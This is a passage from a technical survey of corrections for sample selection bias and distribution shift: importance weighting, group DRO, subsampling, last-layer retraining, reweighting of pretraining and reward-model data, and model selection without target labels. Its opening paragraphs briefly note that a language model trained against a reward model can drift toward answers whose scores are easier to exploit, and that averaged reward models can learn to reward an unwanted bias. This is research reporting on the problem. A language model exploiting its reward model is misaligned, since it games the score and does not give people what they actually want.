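Researchers have since applied parameter averaging to reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then used to score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that this training gradually shifts the distribution of answers away from the one the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores can become inaccurate or easier to exploit.

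WARM, a 2024 method, averages the parameters of several reward models that start from the same network and train with different settings. WARP, a follow-up from the same year, averages the language models instead. The decomposition suggests that WARM should help when the reward models disagree about unfamiliar answers, and do little when they have all learned to reward the wrong thing. In *Alignment Tampering* (May 2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee trained WARM on comparisons in which the better answers also tended to contain an unwanted bias. The averaged reward model favoured the bias too, which fits the second prediction.

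## Why weighting often changes little in deep networks

Importance weighting and group DRO both make some mistakes count more than others. A large neural network may make no mistakes on its training data, because it has enough parameters to fit every example. Fitting one example then doesn't require fitting another less well, whatever their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photos, half of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photos the network classified as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test photo's label, compared with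 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the weights, because each of the 17 was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

Weights might not matter simply because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped. If dogs count 256 times as much as cats, the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on unlimited data of this kind would call every photo a dog. The trained networks did not do this, because they had memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones.

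The effect of weighting also faded when BERT, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With extreme weights, though, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so weights can still affect its predictions in ordinary use.

### Two training points

A small example shows why the effect fades. Suppose there are two training points, one at $x=1$ with label "yes" and one at $x=-1$ with label "no". The classifier computes a score $ax+b$ and predicts "yes" if it is positive, so its boundary is at $-b/a$. The margins $m_1 = a+b$ and $m_2 = a-b$ measure how confidently it gets each point right. Give the first point a weight of $w$ and use the exponential loss, which logistic loss approaches when margins are large:

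$$\text{loss} = w\,e^{-m_1} + e^{-m_2}.$$

Starting from $a=b=0$ and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$m_1 = \ln(1+2wt), \qquad m_2 = \ln(1+2t), \qquad \text{boundary} = -\frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1+m_2},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. With equal weights, the boundary is always at 0. The table shows what happens with $w=25$.

| Training time $t$ | Weighted loss | Boundary |
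|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 26 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.56 |
| 100 | 0.010 | −0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | −0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | −0.10 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary almost onto the other point. But in the long run it adds only $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ to $m_1$, while both margins keep growing, so the boundary moves back to 0, halfway between the points. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training point.

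Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weighting doesn't change the maximum-margin separator, the boundary furthest from the data. Giving an example a weight of 25 is the same as including 25 copies of it, and the copies all lie in the same place, so the boundary doesn't move. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent on logistic loss approaches this separator whenever a linear model can separate the classes.

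A penalty on the size of the parameters stops the margins from growing and preserves some of the weight's effect. Adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss puts the boundary at −0.54 for $\mu=1$, −0.26 for $\mu=0.01$ and −0.16 for $\mu=0.0001$. Byrd and Lipton also found that this kind of penalty restored part of the effect in their networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and doesn't stop the parameters from growing, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that a developer who has worked out the right importance weights must then tune an apparently unrelated setting to decide how much those weights count.

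### What the weights do before they fade

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that linear models trained on separable data converge to the same maximum-margin separator under any bounded positive weights. The weights change only how fast training approaches it. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. In the two-point example, halving the boundary's remaining shift eventually requires roughly squaring the training time. The bound is smaller when the weights emphasise the points closest to the boundary, so such weights can speed up training.

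If a linear model can't separate the classes, the weights permanently affect its fit where the classes overlap. Xu and colleagues also bound the target error of neural networks. One term in their bound grows with the square root of the second moment of the importance weights and shrinks as the margin grows. So a mismatch in probability mass between the training and target distributions still makes learning harder, even when the weights have no effect on the final network.

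More recent work explains why weighting helps early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and to separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it began to distinguish the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

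They reproduce this in a simplified model where the time needed to learn a distinction can be calculated. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, unweighted training takes about $\sqrt R$ times as long to tell rare classes apart as it does common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency make these times equal, but the final model is the same with or without the weights. A developer who relies on weights therefore needs to stop training early and needs a way to decide when.

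### Group DRO

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that group DRO often has the same problem, even though it changes its weights during training. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every label. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO must therefore all end at those parameters if they drive the training error to zero.

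Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value. A small penalty on the parameters doesn't help either. If the penalised model's training loss is below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most about a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. The penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

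These theorems apply to networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training, and they assume that training continues indefinitely. Practical networks meet neither condition exactly, but the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show much of the predicted pattern.

The Waterbirds dataset places birds cut from photos onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can learn to rely on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The table shows test accuracy.

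| Dataset and training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
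| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and group DRO did not help on CelebA. The strong penalty was 1,000 times the usual one on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. It stopped the networks from fitting every image, so the training method now affected which groups had the errors. Under ERM, the errors were concentrated in the small groups, which is why regularisation alone lowered its worst-group accuracy. Group DRO prevented this while lowering average accuracy by at most three points.

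In Sagawa and colleagues' results, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points under standard training, although they write that it brought no improvement. Weights can evidently still matter after a network has fitted every training image, as one would expect if their effect fades as slowly as $1/\ln t$.

Ordinary weighting also works better with regularisation. In a wider search over penalties and stopping times, giving all groups equal total weight raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, it raised accuracy from 47.8% to 83.3%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, equal group weights did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

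These datasets suit the method well because they have known groups and one obvious misleading feature. Zhai and colleagues cite two 2021 benchmark studies of more realistic shifts, in which such methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping.

### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the cause of the fading is the loss function rather than the size of the network. Exponential and logistic losses fall so quickly that multiplying one by 25 is equivalent to shifting the margin by a constant. They propose a loss that falls more slowly once the margin $m$ passes a threshold $\beta$:

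$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{\alpha}} \qquad \text{for } m \ge \beta.$$

Below $\beta$, the loss can be logistic or linear, as long as the two pieces join smoothly. For a linear model on separable data, they prove that gradient descent approaches the direction $\theta$ of length 1 that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}},$$

with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The weights remain in this formula however long training lasts. In the two-point example with $\alpha=1$, the ratio of the margins approaches $w^{1/3}$. A weight of 25 keeps the boundary at −0.49 permanently.

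They study two classes that are equally common in the target but very unequal in the training data, with a ratio of $\tau$ to 1. The usual importance weights would favour the rare class by a factor of $\tau$. Because of the cube root, their guarantee instead uses a factor of about $\tau^3$, which balances the two classes' influence on training. Under their assumptions, which include far more input dimensions than examples, the target error can then approach zero in cases where the maximum-margin separator is wrong at least an eighth of the time.

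A 2021 paper tested a new loss on networks trained until they fitted every example. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other used a small sample of CelebA. The new loss beat weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, by up to nine percentage points. With early stopping, the advantage remained statistically significant only on the cats and dogs task. On that task, a rival loss that adjusts the scores for each class beat the new one by two points after extensive tuning.

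The new loss doesn't entirely resolve Byrd and Lipton's objection, because the influence of a given weight now depends on $\alpha$. In the two-point example, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 moves the boundary from −0.49 to −0.38. The researchers tuned both $\alpha$ and the exponent on the weights in their final comparison.

### Subsampling

Deleting training examples affects a network's predictions in a way that down-weighting them does not. When Byrd and Lipton removed many of one class's training photos, the network predicted that class less often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

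Suppose two classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of −3 and 3, and the training set contains 1,000 examples of the first and 20 of the second. On average, the example nearest the other class lies 3.2 from its class's mean in the large class, but only 1.9 in the small one. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between these two examples, so it averages about 0.69 instead of 0. A boundary at 0.69 misclassifies 1.0% of the small class, compared with 0.13% for a boundary at 0. Weighting doesn't move the two examples, so the maximum-margin boundary stays where it is, but keeping only 20 of the 1,000 brings the average boundary back to 0. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses this effect and shows that it depends on the tails of the distributions.

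In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that simply balancing classes or groups, by subsampling or reweighting, matched the best methods of the time. Training was also faster, with no additional settings to tune. They found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

The drawback of subsampling is that it discards data. Making the Waterbirds groups equal in size would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Rejection sampling left the health service with 40 volunteers, which would be too few to train a large network from scratch.

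### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a less wasteful approach that keeps the full dataset for most of the training. The developer trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes every layer but the last and fits a new last layer on held-out data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The idea is that the ERM network has already learned useful features for every group but combines them badly. For example, a network trained on Waterbirds may recognise the bird but still give too much weight to the background.

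Later studies found that retraining helped somewhat even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examined why. The researchers first suspected that the new layer converges to a better maximum-margin separator, but they found that it approaches that separator extremely slowly. In their experiments, retraining did no better than ERM when the held-out and training data had the same group balance, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out data was better balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance of the held-out data. The developer needs group labels only for those held-out examples.

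Some variants don't need group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct label, and adjusts for class size. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ gets 30 times the weight of one in the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. Hill and colleagues conclude that this method works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly.

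*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for group robustness. It learns a weight for each example by calculating how the example affects the retrained layer, which takes much less computation than calculating its effect on the whole network.

The method can't supply features that the network never learned. If 20 old volunteers were too few for the network to learn the warning signs specific to old age, a new final layer can't use those signs. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains vulnerable to misleading correlations.

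### Language models and pretraining data

Large language models rarely fit every example during pretraining. Developers typically train on most of the text only about once, and the next word is seldom certain, so the loss stays well above zero. Each batch is new to the model, and weighting its examples changes what the model learns. The effect of weighting could still shrink with enough data and a flexible enough model, as it does for any well-specified model.

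*Beyond Data Schedule* (October 2026) tests this directly. Its method, LARE, gives each type of text a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current average loss, then scales the weights to average 1 over all tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and changed only the weighting rule between runs. Under LARE, the weight for mathematics settled at two to three times the weight for knowledge. The final model performed about as well as one trained with a fixed ratio of two, which the researchers had found by trying several. A ratio of two raises mathematics from 12.5% to 22% of the total weight.

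Other methods follow nearly the opposite rule. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and others that gives more weight to text with a higher loss, which reportedly speeds up convergence and improves performance. *ToReMi* (2025) adjusts weights by topic, also based on the training loss. Both methods are meant to make training more efficient, not to correct for a known difference between source and target. ADAPT, also covered in *DataFlex*, is closer to importance weighting because it favours text that resembles a chosen validation set.

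### Weighting preference data

Reward models offer almost ideal conditions for importance weighting. As the previous section noted, a language model's answers drift away from the ones that people compared as it trains to earn higher scores. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this by weighting each old comparison of answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ to a prompt $s$:

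$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_1 \mid s)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(a_2 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1 \mid s)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a_2 \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the current or original language model writes the answer. The developer can calculate these probabilities exactly. Covariate shift is plausible, since people's preference between two given texts shouldn't depend on which model wrote them. There is also no missing support, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability.

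The obstacle to weighting is that the original and target distributions put most of their probability in different places. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that, under the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, the ideal model multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward $r$ by a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the second moment of the normalized weights is 55 for $\beta=0.5$ and about 9 million for $\beta=0.25$.

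Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, and also use a relative ratio. The exponent alone would give a pair of answers that has become a million times more likely a weight of 1.014. They retrain the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples, then continue training the language model. The table shows how often the language model's answers beat reference answers, as judged by a larger reward model used in place of human judges.

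| Task and language model | Standard training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries, but most of them may not come from the weights. At each retraining, the researchers also changed the penalty so that it kept the language model close to its current version instead of the original. In a separate test with Pythia 1B, standard training scored 59.6%, and changing the penalty while keeping the old reward model scored 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. These were single runs, and scores in the main experiment had a standard deviation of two to three points between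 runs. The full method's one-point gain over the penalty change alone could easily be noise, and its four-point gain with two retrainings is only suggestive.

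## Testing and choosing a correction without target labels

Every correction so far leaves the developers with choices, such as whether to weight at all, where to clip the weights, and how large to make an uncertainty set. Developers usually make these choices by cross-validation. They divide the labelled data into, say, five folds, train on four, measure the loss on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used once for testing. With a biased sample, this measures the loss on the source. In the three-band example, the measured loss would be about 7.1% for model A and about 15.1% for model B, so the developers would wrongly choose model A. Recruiting more volunteers would make them more confident in that choice without correcting it.

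In *ReverseTesting* (2006), Fan and Davidson measured how badly cross-validation can fail when the training sample is biased. They sorted the training data of five small datasets by the first attribute, deleted the first quarter, and trained a decision tree, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a support vector machine on the rest. They then checked whether cross-validation could predict which learner in each pair was more accurate on the unaltered test set. Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times, was right for 17 of 30 pairs. Leave-one-out validation was right for 15, no better than chance. Ten-fold cross-validation's accuracy estimates were off by 6.2 percentage points on average and 20.9 at worst.

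### Importance-weighted cross-validation

In 2007, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed multiplying each held-out loss by its importance weight. Let $V_k$ be the $k$-th fold and $h_{-k}$ the model trained without it. The score is

$$\hat R_{\text{cv}} = \frac1n \sum_k \sum_{i \in V_k} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(h_{-k}(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The model $h_{-k}$ has never seen fold $k$, so we can treat it as fixed when we average over the examples in that fold. The weighting identity from the first section then applies:

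$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h_{-k}(x),y) \,\big|\, h_{-k}\big] = R_{\text{tgt}}(h_{-k}).$$

The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss of models trained on four fifths of the data. It remains unbiased however the developer trained those models, so the same score can be used to compare unweighted, weighted, minimax and averaged models. Unbiasedness requires covariate shift, full support and correct weights. The developer can't use the score to choose between two ways of estimating the weights, because it assumes the weights are correct.

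An unbiased score can still be very noisy. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, compare the variance of a single weighted loss with the variance of a loss on a real target example. Rearranged, their result is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{src}}(w\ell) = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{tgt}}(\ell) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\big[(w-1)\,\ell^2\big].$$

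For model A, the first term is 0.18 and the second is 4.8, so the variance is 27 times what it would be with target labels. The extra noise can change which setting scores best. Correcting one mistake in the oldest band improves the score as much as correcting almost 90 in the youngest, so the developer may choose a regularisation penalty because it works well for one or two people. As with any weighted average, the noise grows quickly as the source becomes narrower than the target.

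### Reducing the noise with a control variate

The average weight over the source is exactly 1. If the weights in a sample happen to average 1.3, the weighted loss is probably too high as well, and the developer can subtract the expected excess. Kouw and colleagues use the weights in this way as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that moves together with the one being estimated:

$$\hat R_\beta = \frac1n \sum_i \Big[w(x_i)\,\ell_i - \beta\,\big(w(x_i) - 1\big)\Big], \qquad \beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w\ell,\, w)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}.$$

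The subtracted term has mean zero, so it adds no bias if $\beta$ is fixed in advance. Estimating $\beta$ from the same data adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$.

For model A on 1,000 volunteers, the best $\beta$ is 0.40, which reduces the standard error from 7.1 to 5.5 points. Normalising the weights instead gives 5.8. In large samples, normalising has the same effect as setting $\beta$ to the model's error rate, so the control variate with the best $\beta$ does at least as well.

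Choosing between models depends on the difference between their scores, and the estimate of that difference improves much less. If A and B make mistakes independently, its standard error falls only from 7.5 to 7.1 points, which is still larger than the true difference of 6.5. This is because the control variate removes the noise from having too many or too few old volunteers, but not the noise from which 20 old people signed up.

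Kouw and colleagues tested the control variate by using five-fold cross-validation to choose the penalty for a weighted least-squares classifier. Their synthetic task had 50 source examples and two inputs, and they repeated it 100,000 times for each source width. Over all repetitions, the control variate made almost no difference. In the tenth of samples with the most variable weights, plain weighted cross-validation led to clearly worse models, and adding the control variate prevented this. The control variate did help on average when the researchers estimated the synthetic task's weights by kernel mean matching or KLIEP. It also helped on average on weather records used to predict high-ozone days, where the 80 labelled days were clustered around one date.

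With so many repetitions, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the paper's tiny p-values are little evidence that the benefit is large. But the method takes almost no computation and did no harm in these tests, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Reverse testing

Fan and Davidson proposed a way to rank two learning algorithms without importance weights. It uses the target's inputs and the source's labels:

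1. Train algorithms A and B on the labelled source data.
2. Use each of the two models to label the unlabelled target sample. This gives two versions of the target sample, one with A's labels and one with B's.
3. Train both algorithms on both versions, which gives four new models.
4. Measure the accuracy of the four new models on the source data, where the true labels are known.
5. If both algorithms do better when trained on B's labels, rank B first. If both do better on A's labels, rank A first. Otherwise, declare the comparison undecided.

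The procedure is based on the idea that the better model labels the target data more accurately, and that an algorithm should learn more from more accurate labels. It trains six models to compare two algorithms, whereas ten-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times trains 2,000.

On the five biased datasets, reverse testing ordered 25 of the 30 pairs of learners correctly, ordered two incorrectly and left three undecided. Fan and Davidson also tried it on two larger problems, choosing whom to ask for a charitable donation and choosing which credit card transactions to investigate for fraud. The fraud problem used earlier months as the source and the last month as the target. Across these two problems, reverse testing ordered all 12 pairs correctly, compared with seven for cross-validation.

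The small datasets provide weaker evidence than the figure of 25 suggests. On one of them, the best and worst of the four learners differed by only one percentage point on the test set, so the "true" order is uncertain. The researchers also counted a tie in one of the 30 pairs as a win for the decision tree.

Reverse testing also gets the three-band example wrong. Suppose both algorithms are flexible enough to copy whatever labels they receive. The models trained on A's labels will then behave like A, and the ones trained on B's labels will behave like B. The last step scores all of these models on the volunteers, which brings the source's mix of ages back in. The models that behave like A make fewer mistakes there, so reverse testing picks A. The method adds information only when the retrained models can't copy their labels exactly and the target's inputs therefore affect what they learn.

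Fan and Davidson accept that the ranking can fail if selection is very skewed over a large part of the input space. In simulations with yes/no inputs, the relation they rely on held about 99.9% of the time. They also warn that when labels are noisy, a target sample with more correct labels may not produce a more accurate model. If part of the target input space has no source examples, there are no source labels to check either model's predictions there. Reverse testing is therefore an easy second check when the shift is moderate, but it is unreliable when a few rare examples matter most.

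### Head-to-head tests

Researchers who propose a correction usually test it on problems they chose for it. A group at Delft University of Technology has run several broader comparisons. The most recent, Tociu's master's thesis *Selection bias in bioinformatics* (January 2026), compared 11 methods, including kernel mean matching, KLIEP and the robust bias-aware classifier. The others were a second minimax method, self-training and co-training (which add the model's own confident predictions to the training data), two methods that map source and target inputs into a common space, and three neural networks that learn to make source and target look alike.

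The first half of the thesis uses five classification tasks with artificial bias. Tociu set aside half of each dataset as an unlabelled sample of the population and a tenth as an unbiased test set. From the rest, he selected only 60 or 100 training examples, most of them from one cluster within each class. With 100 biased examples, the median accuracy of logistic regression was 14 to 26 percentage points lower than with all the unbiased data. Most of that loss came from the bias rather than the small sample size, since training on 100 randomly chosen examples gave accuracy 10 to 26 points higher than training on the biased ones.

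The corrections recovered little of it. Only subspace alignment, one of the two mapping methods, consistently beat the uncorrected model, and it did so on three of the five datasets. On one dataset, six of the 11 methods, including both minimax methods, were significantly worse than no correction at both sample sizes. More unlabelled data did not reliably help. On the credit card default data, kernel mean matching and the robust classifier were significantly worse with the whole unlabelled sample than with a tenth of it.

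The corrections did poorly partly because Tociu had tuned each method by ordinary cross-validation on the biased data. When he tuned them with labelled examples from the unbiased pool instead, a method beat both the uncorrected model and its own earlier version in ten of the 55 combinations of method and dataset, including KLIEP on two datasets. A developer without target labels can't tune this way, but the result shows that a correction can fail because of its tuning. Tociu compared only these two ways of tuning, so we don't know how much of the improvement importance-weighted cross-validation would have achieved.

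The second half uses ten protein tasks where the bias came from how biologists collected the data. In some, researchers had annotated the training proteins earlier than the test proteins. In others, the data covered only well-studied functions. Each task had between 32,000 and 63,000 labelled proteins and 135 to 677 inputs. The table counts the tasks on which a method's F1 score differed significantly from that of uncorrected logistic regression. (F1 is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.)

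| Method | Tasks with a better score | Tasks with a worse score |
|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 6 | 1 |
| Kernel mean matching | 6 | 3 |
| Subspace alignment | 6 | 1 |
| DANN (neural network) | 5 | 2 |
| WDGRL (neural network) | 5 | 2 |

Co-training was worse than no correction on six tasks, in one case by 0.245. The robust bias-aware classifier ran on only one of the ten tasks, and the other minimax method ran on none, because both stopped with errors. Tociu attributes the errors to the large number of inputs.

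These counts make importance weighting look better than the artificial tests did, but the ten runs of each task reused the same training and test proteins and changed only the unlabelled sample. The significance tests therefore ignore chance variation in which proteins ended up in the test set, and they counted differences as small as 0.005 as significant. The largest gains also came on a task where only about 2% of the proteins were positive, and KLIEP raised F1 from 0.27 to about 0.51. With so few positives, F1 depends heavily on how many positives a model predicts, so part of the gain may come from a shifted threshold.

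In the thesis, KLIEP and kernel mean matching also usually did better when the unlabelled data were 50,000 proteins from a broad database than when they were the few thousand test proteins. Developers choosing which unlabelled data to collect for weighting can therefore do at least as well with a large sample of the general population as with a small sample of the exact cases the model will be used on.

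### Earlier comparisons from the same group

Two bachelor's theses from 2023 reported better results for the corrections. Tociu (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Importance Weighting Techniques in Mitigating Sample Selection Bias*, applied kernel mean matching and KLIEP to synthetic data with two inputs. When selection depended on the inputs, both beat unweighted logistic regression over much of the range of sample sizes, and often matched a model trained on unbiased data. With fewer than about 50 examples, they could do worse than no correction. With more inputs, KLIEP closed only 0.4% to 7.7% of the accuracy gap between biased and unbiased training. The share that kernel mean matching closed fell by 24 to 41 percentage points as the number of inputs rose from 10 to 50.

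These results overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because the thesis reports the best-performing kernel width for each experiment, and finding that width requires the test labels. The same thesis also found that when selection depended on the label, reweighting the two classes to equal totals matched the unbiased model at every level of imbalance, while KLIEP and kernel mean matching did worse once the imbalance was severe. This fits the earlier advice to use the label proportions to correct selection that depends on the label.

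Khan (2023), in *How effective are minimax methods in mitigating sample selection bias?*, compared the robust bias-aware classifier with logistic regression and a support vector machine. The robust classifier performed worst without bias and best after what Khan calls covariate shift. But that experiment added 2.0 to one input of every training example and kept the labels. This changes the label probabilities at a given input, so it isn't covariate shift and doesn't test the assumption behind the method. A second experiment, closer to real selection, kept only the training examples at the two ends of one input's range. The robust classifier's score dropped the least, but it started lower, so this is only modest evidence in its favour.

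In *DCAST*, Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024) ran a larger comparison, with 30 runs on each of 11 datasets. Their method, DCAST, is a form of self-training. It labels unlabelled examples with the current model, picks confident predictions separately for each class, and keeps a varied subset so that the added examples aren't all similar to those already in the training set. With a neural network, DCAST with a moderate amount of variety beat uncorrected training on all 11 datasets. With logistic regression, DCAST and its simpler variant helped on four datasets and made little difference on the rest.

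The established corrections did badly in the same tests. With logistic regression, kernel mean matching significantly lowered accuracy on five of the 11 datasets, and weights from separately estimated densities did so on ten. The robust bias-aware classifier improved accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on six. The other minimax method improved it on four and lowered it on one, but failed in most runs on handwritten digits. DCAST had the advantage of more unlabelled data, because it used the large unlabelled part of the training set while the other methods used the smaller test set.

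The way the researchers created the bias matters more. Both DCAST's comparison and the artificial half of the 2026 thesis use "hierarchy bias", which finds a cluster within each class and draws most of that class's examples from it. Two examples with the same inputs but different labels can therefore have very different chances of selection. Selection then depends on both the input and the label, and importance weighting and the robust classifier aren't designed to correct that. The tests show that these methods can do harm when their assumption of covariate shift fails, but not how they perform when it holds.

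The Delft researchers Tepeli, de Wolf and Gonçalves (2024) warn in *Metric-DST* that results under artificial bias may not carry over to real tasks. Their own method, another form of self-training, illustrates this on a task with natural selection bias, predicting which pairs of genes a cancer cell can't survive losing together. It significantly beat ordinary training for one of five cancer types with random splits of the data, and for one of five when training and test data shared no genes.

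When experimenters create the bias themselves, they have the missing labels and can show that a correction fails under a particular kind of selection, but not how common that kind is. Student theses can document failures that others can reproduce, such as the crashes of the minimax methods, but they usually rely on one implementation, and a crash may come from the software rather than the method. The three theses also come from the same group as *DCAST* and *Metric-DST*, so these sources are not independent. Tociu suggests WILDS 2.0, a collection of real-world datasets with unlabelled data, as a broader testing ground, but notes that nobody has investigated whether its shifts come from selection bias. The current evidence leaves the ranking of the corrections uncertain, but it shows more clearly that all of them sometimes do worse than no correction, so a developer should always keep an uncorrected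 model for comparison.

### Leaving some patients without a prediction

A developer can also leave the bias in place and restrict where the model is used. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024; journal version October 2025) proposes this for clinical studies that lose some of their patients. Its method, T-Net, trains one neural network on all patients to predict who stayed in the study, and another on those who stayed to predict the outcome. The first network is used to check whether a new patient resembles the study population. If so, the second predicts the outcome, and if not, a clinician decides. MT-Net does the same with a single network that has shared layers and two outputs, and it worked better than T-Net when there was little data.

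The tests of T-Net and MT-Net used synthetic data and two real datasets with artificial selection, one on diabetes and one on COVID-19. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Ignoring the bias lowered AUC by more than 7% on average on the synthetic data, by 3% for diabetes and by 2% for COVID-19. T-Net and MT-Net came close to the performance on patients who really belonged to the study population. Several corrections had a lower AUC than the uncorrected model, including KLIEP on the synthetic data and kernel mean matching on COVID-19.

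The design of this comparison favours the new methods. T-Net is scored only on the patients it accepts, while the other methods have to predict for everyone. The synthetic data are also unusually hard to correct, because the formula that selects patients guarantees that one simple rule predicts every selected patient correctly and every other patient wrongly. A model that learned this rule would look perfect in the study. Kernel mean matching, KLIEP and a neural network correction all did little better than guessing on the unselected patients.

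Chauhan and colleagues don't report the share of patients left without a prediction, which a fair assessment would need. Their experiments set the share of unselected patients at between 5% and 40%, so a perfect selection network would withhold predictions for about that many. The actual networks had AUCs only one to three points below the maximum on the diabetes and COVID-19 data. But a formula based on the inputs determined who was selected there, and real reasons for dropping out are rarely so predictable.

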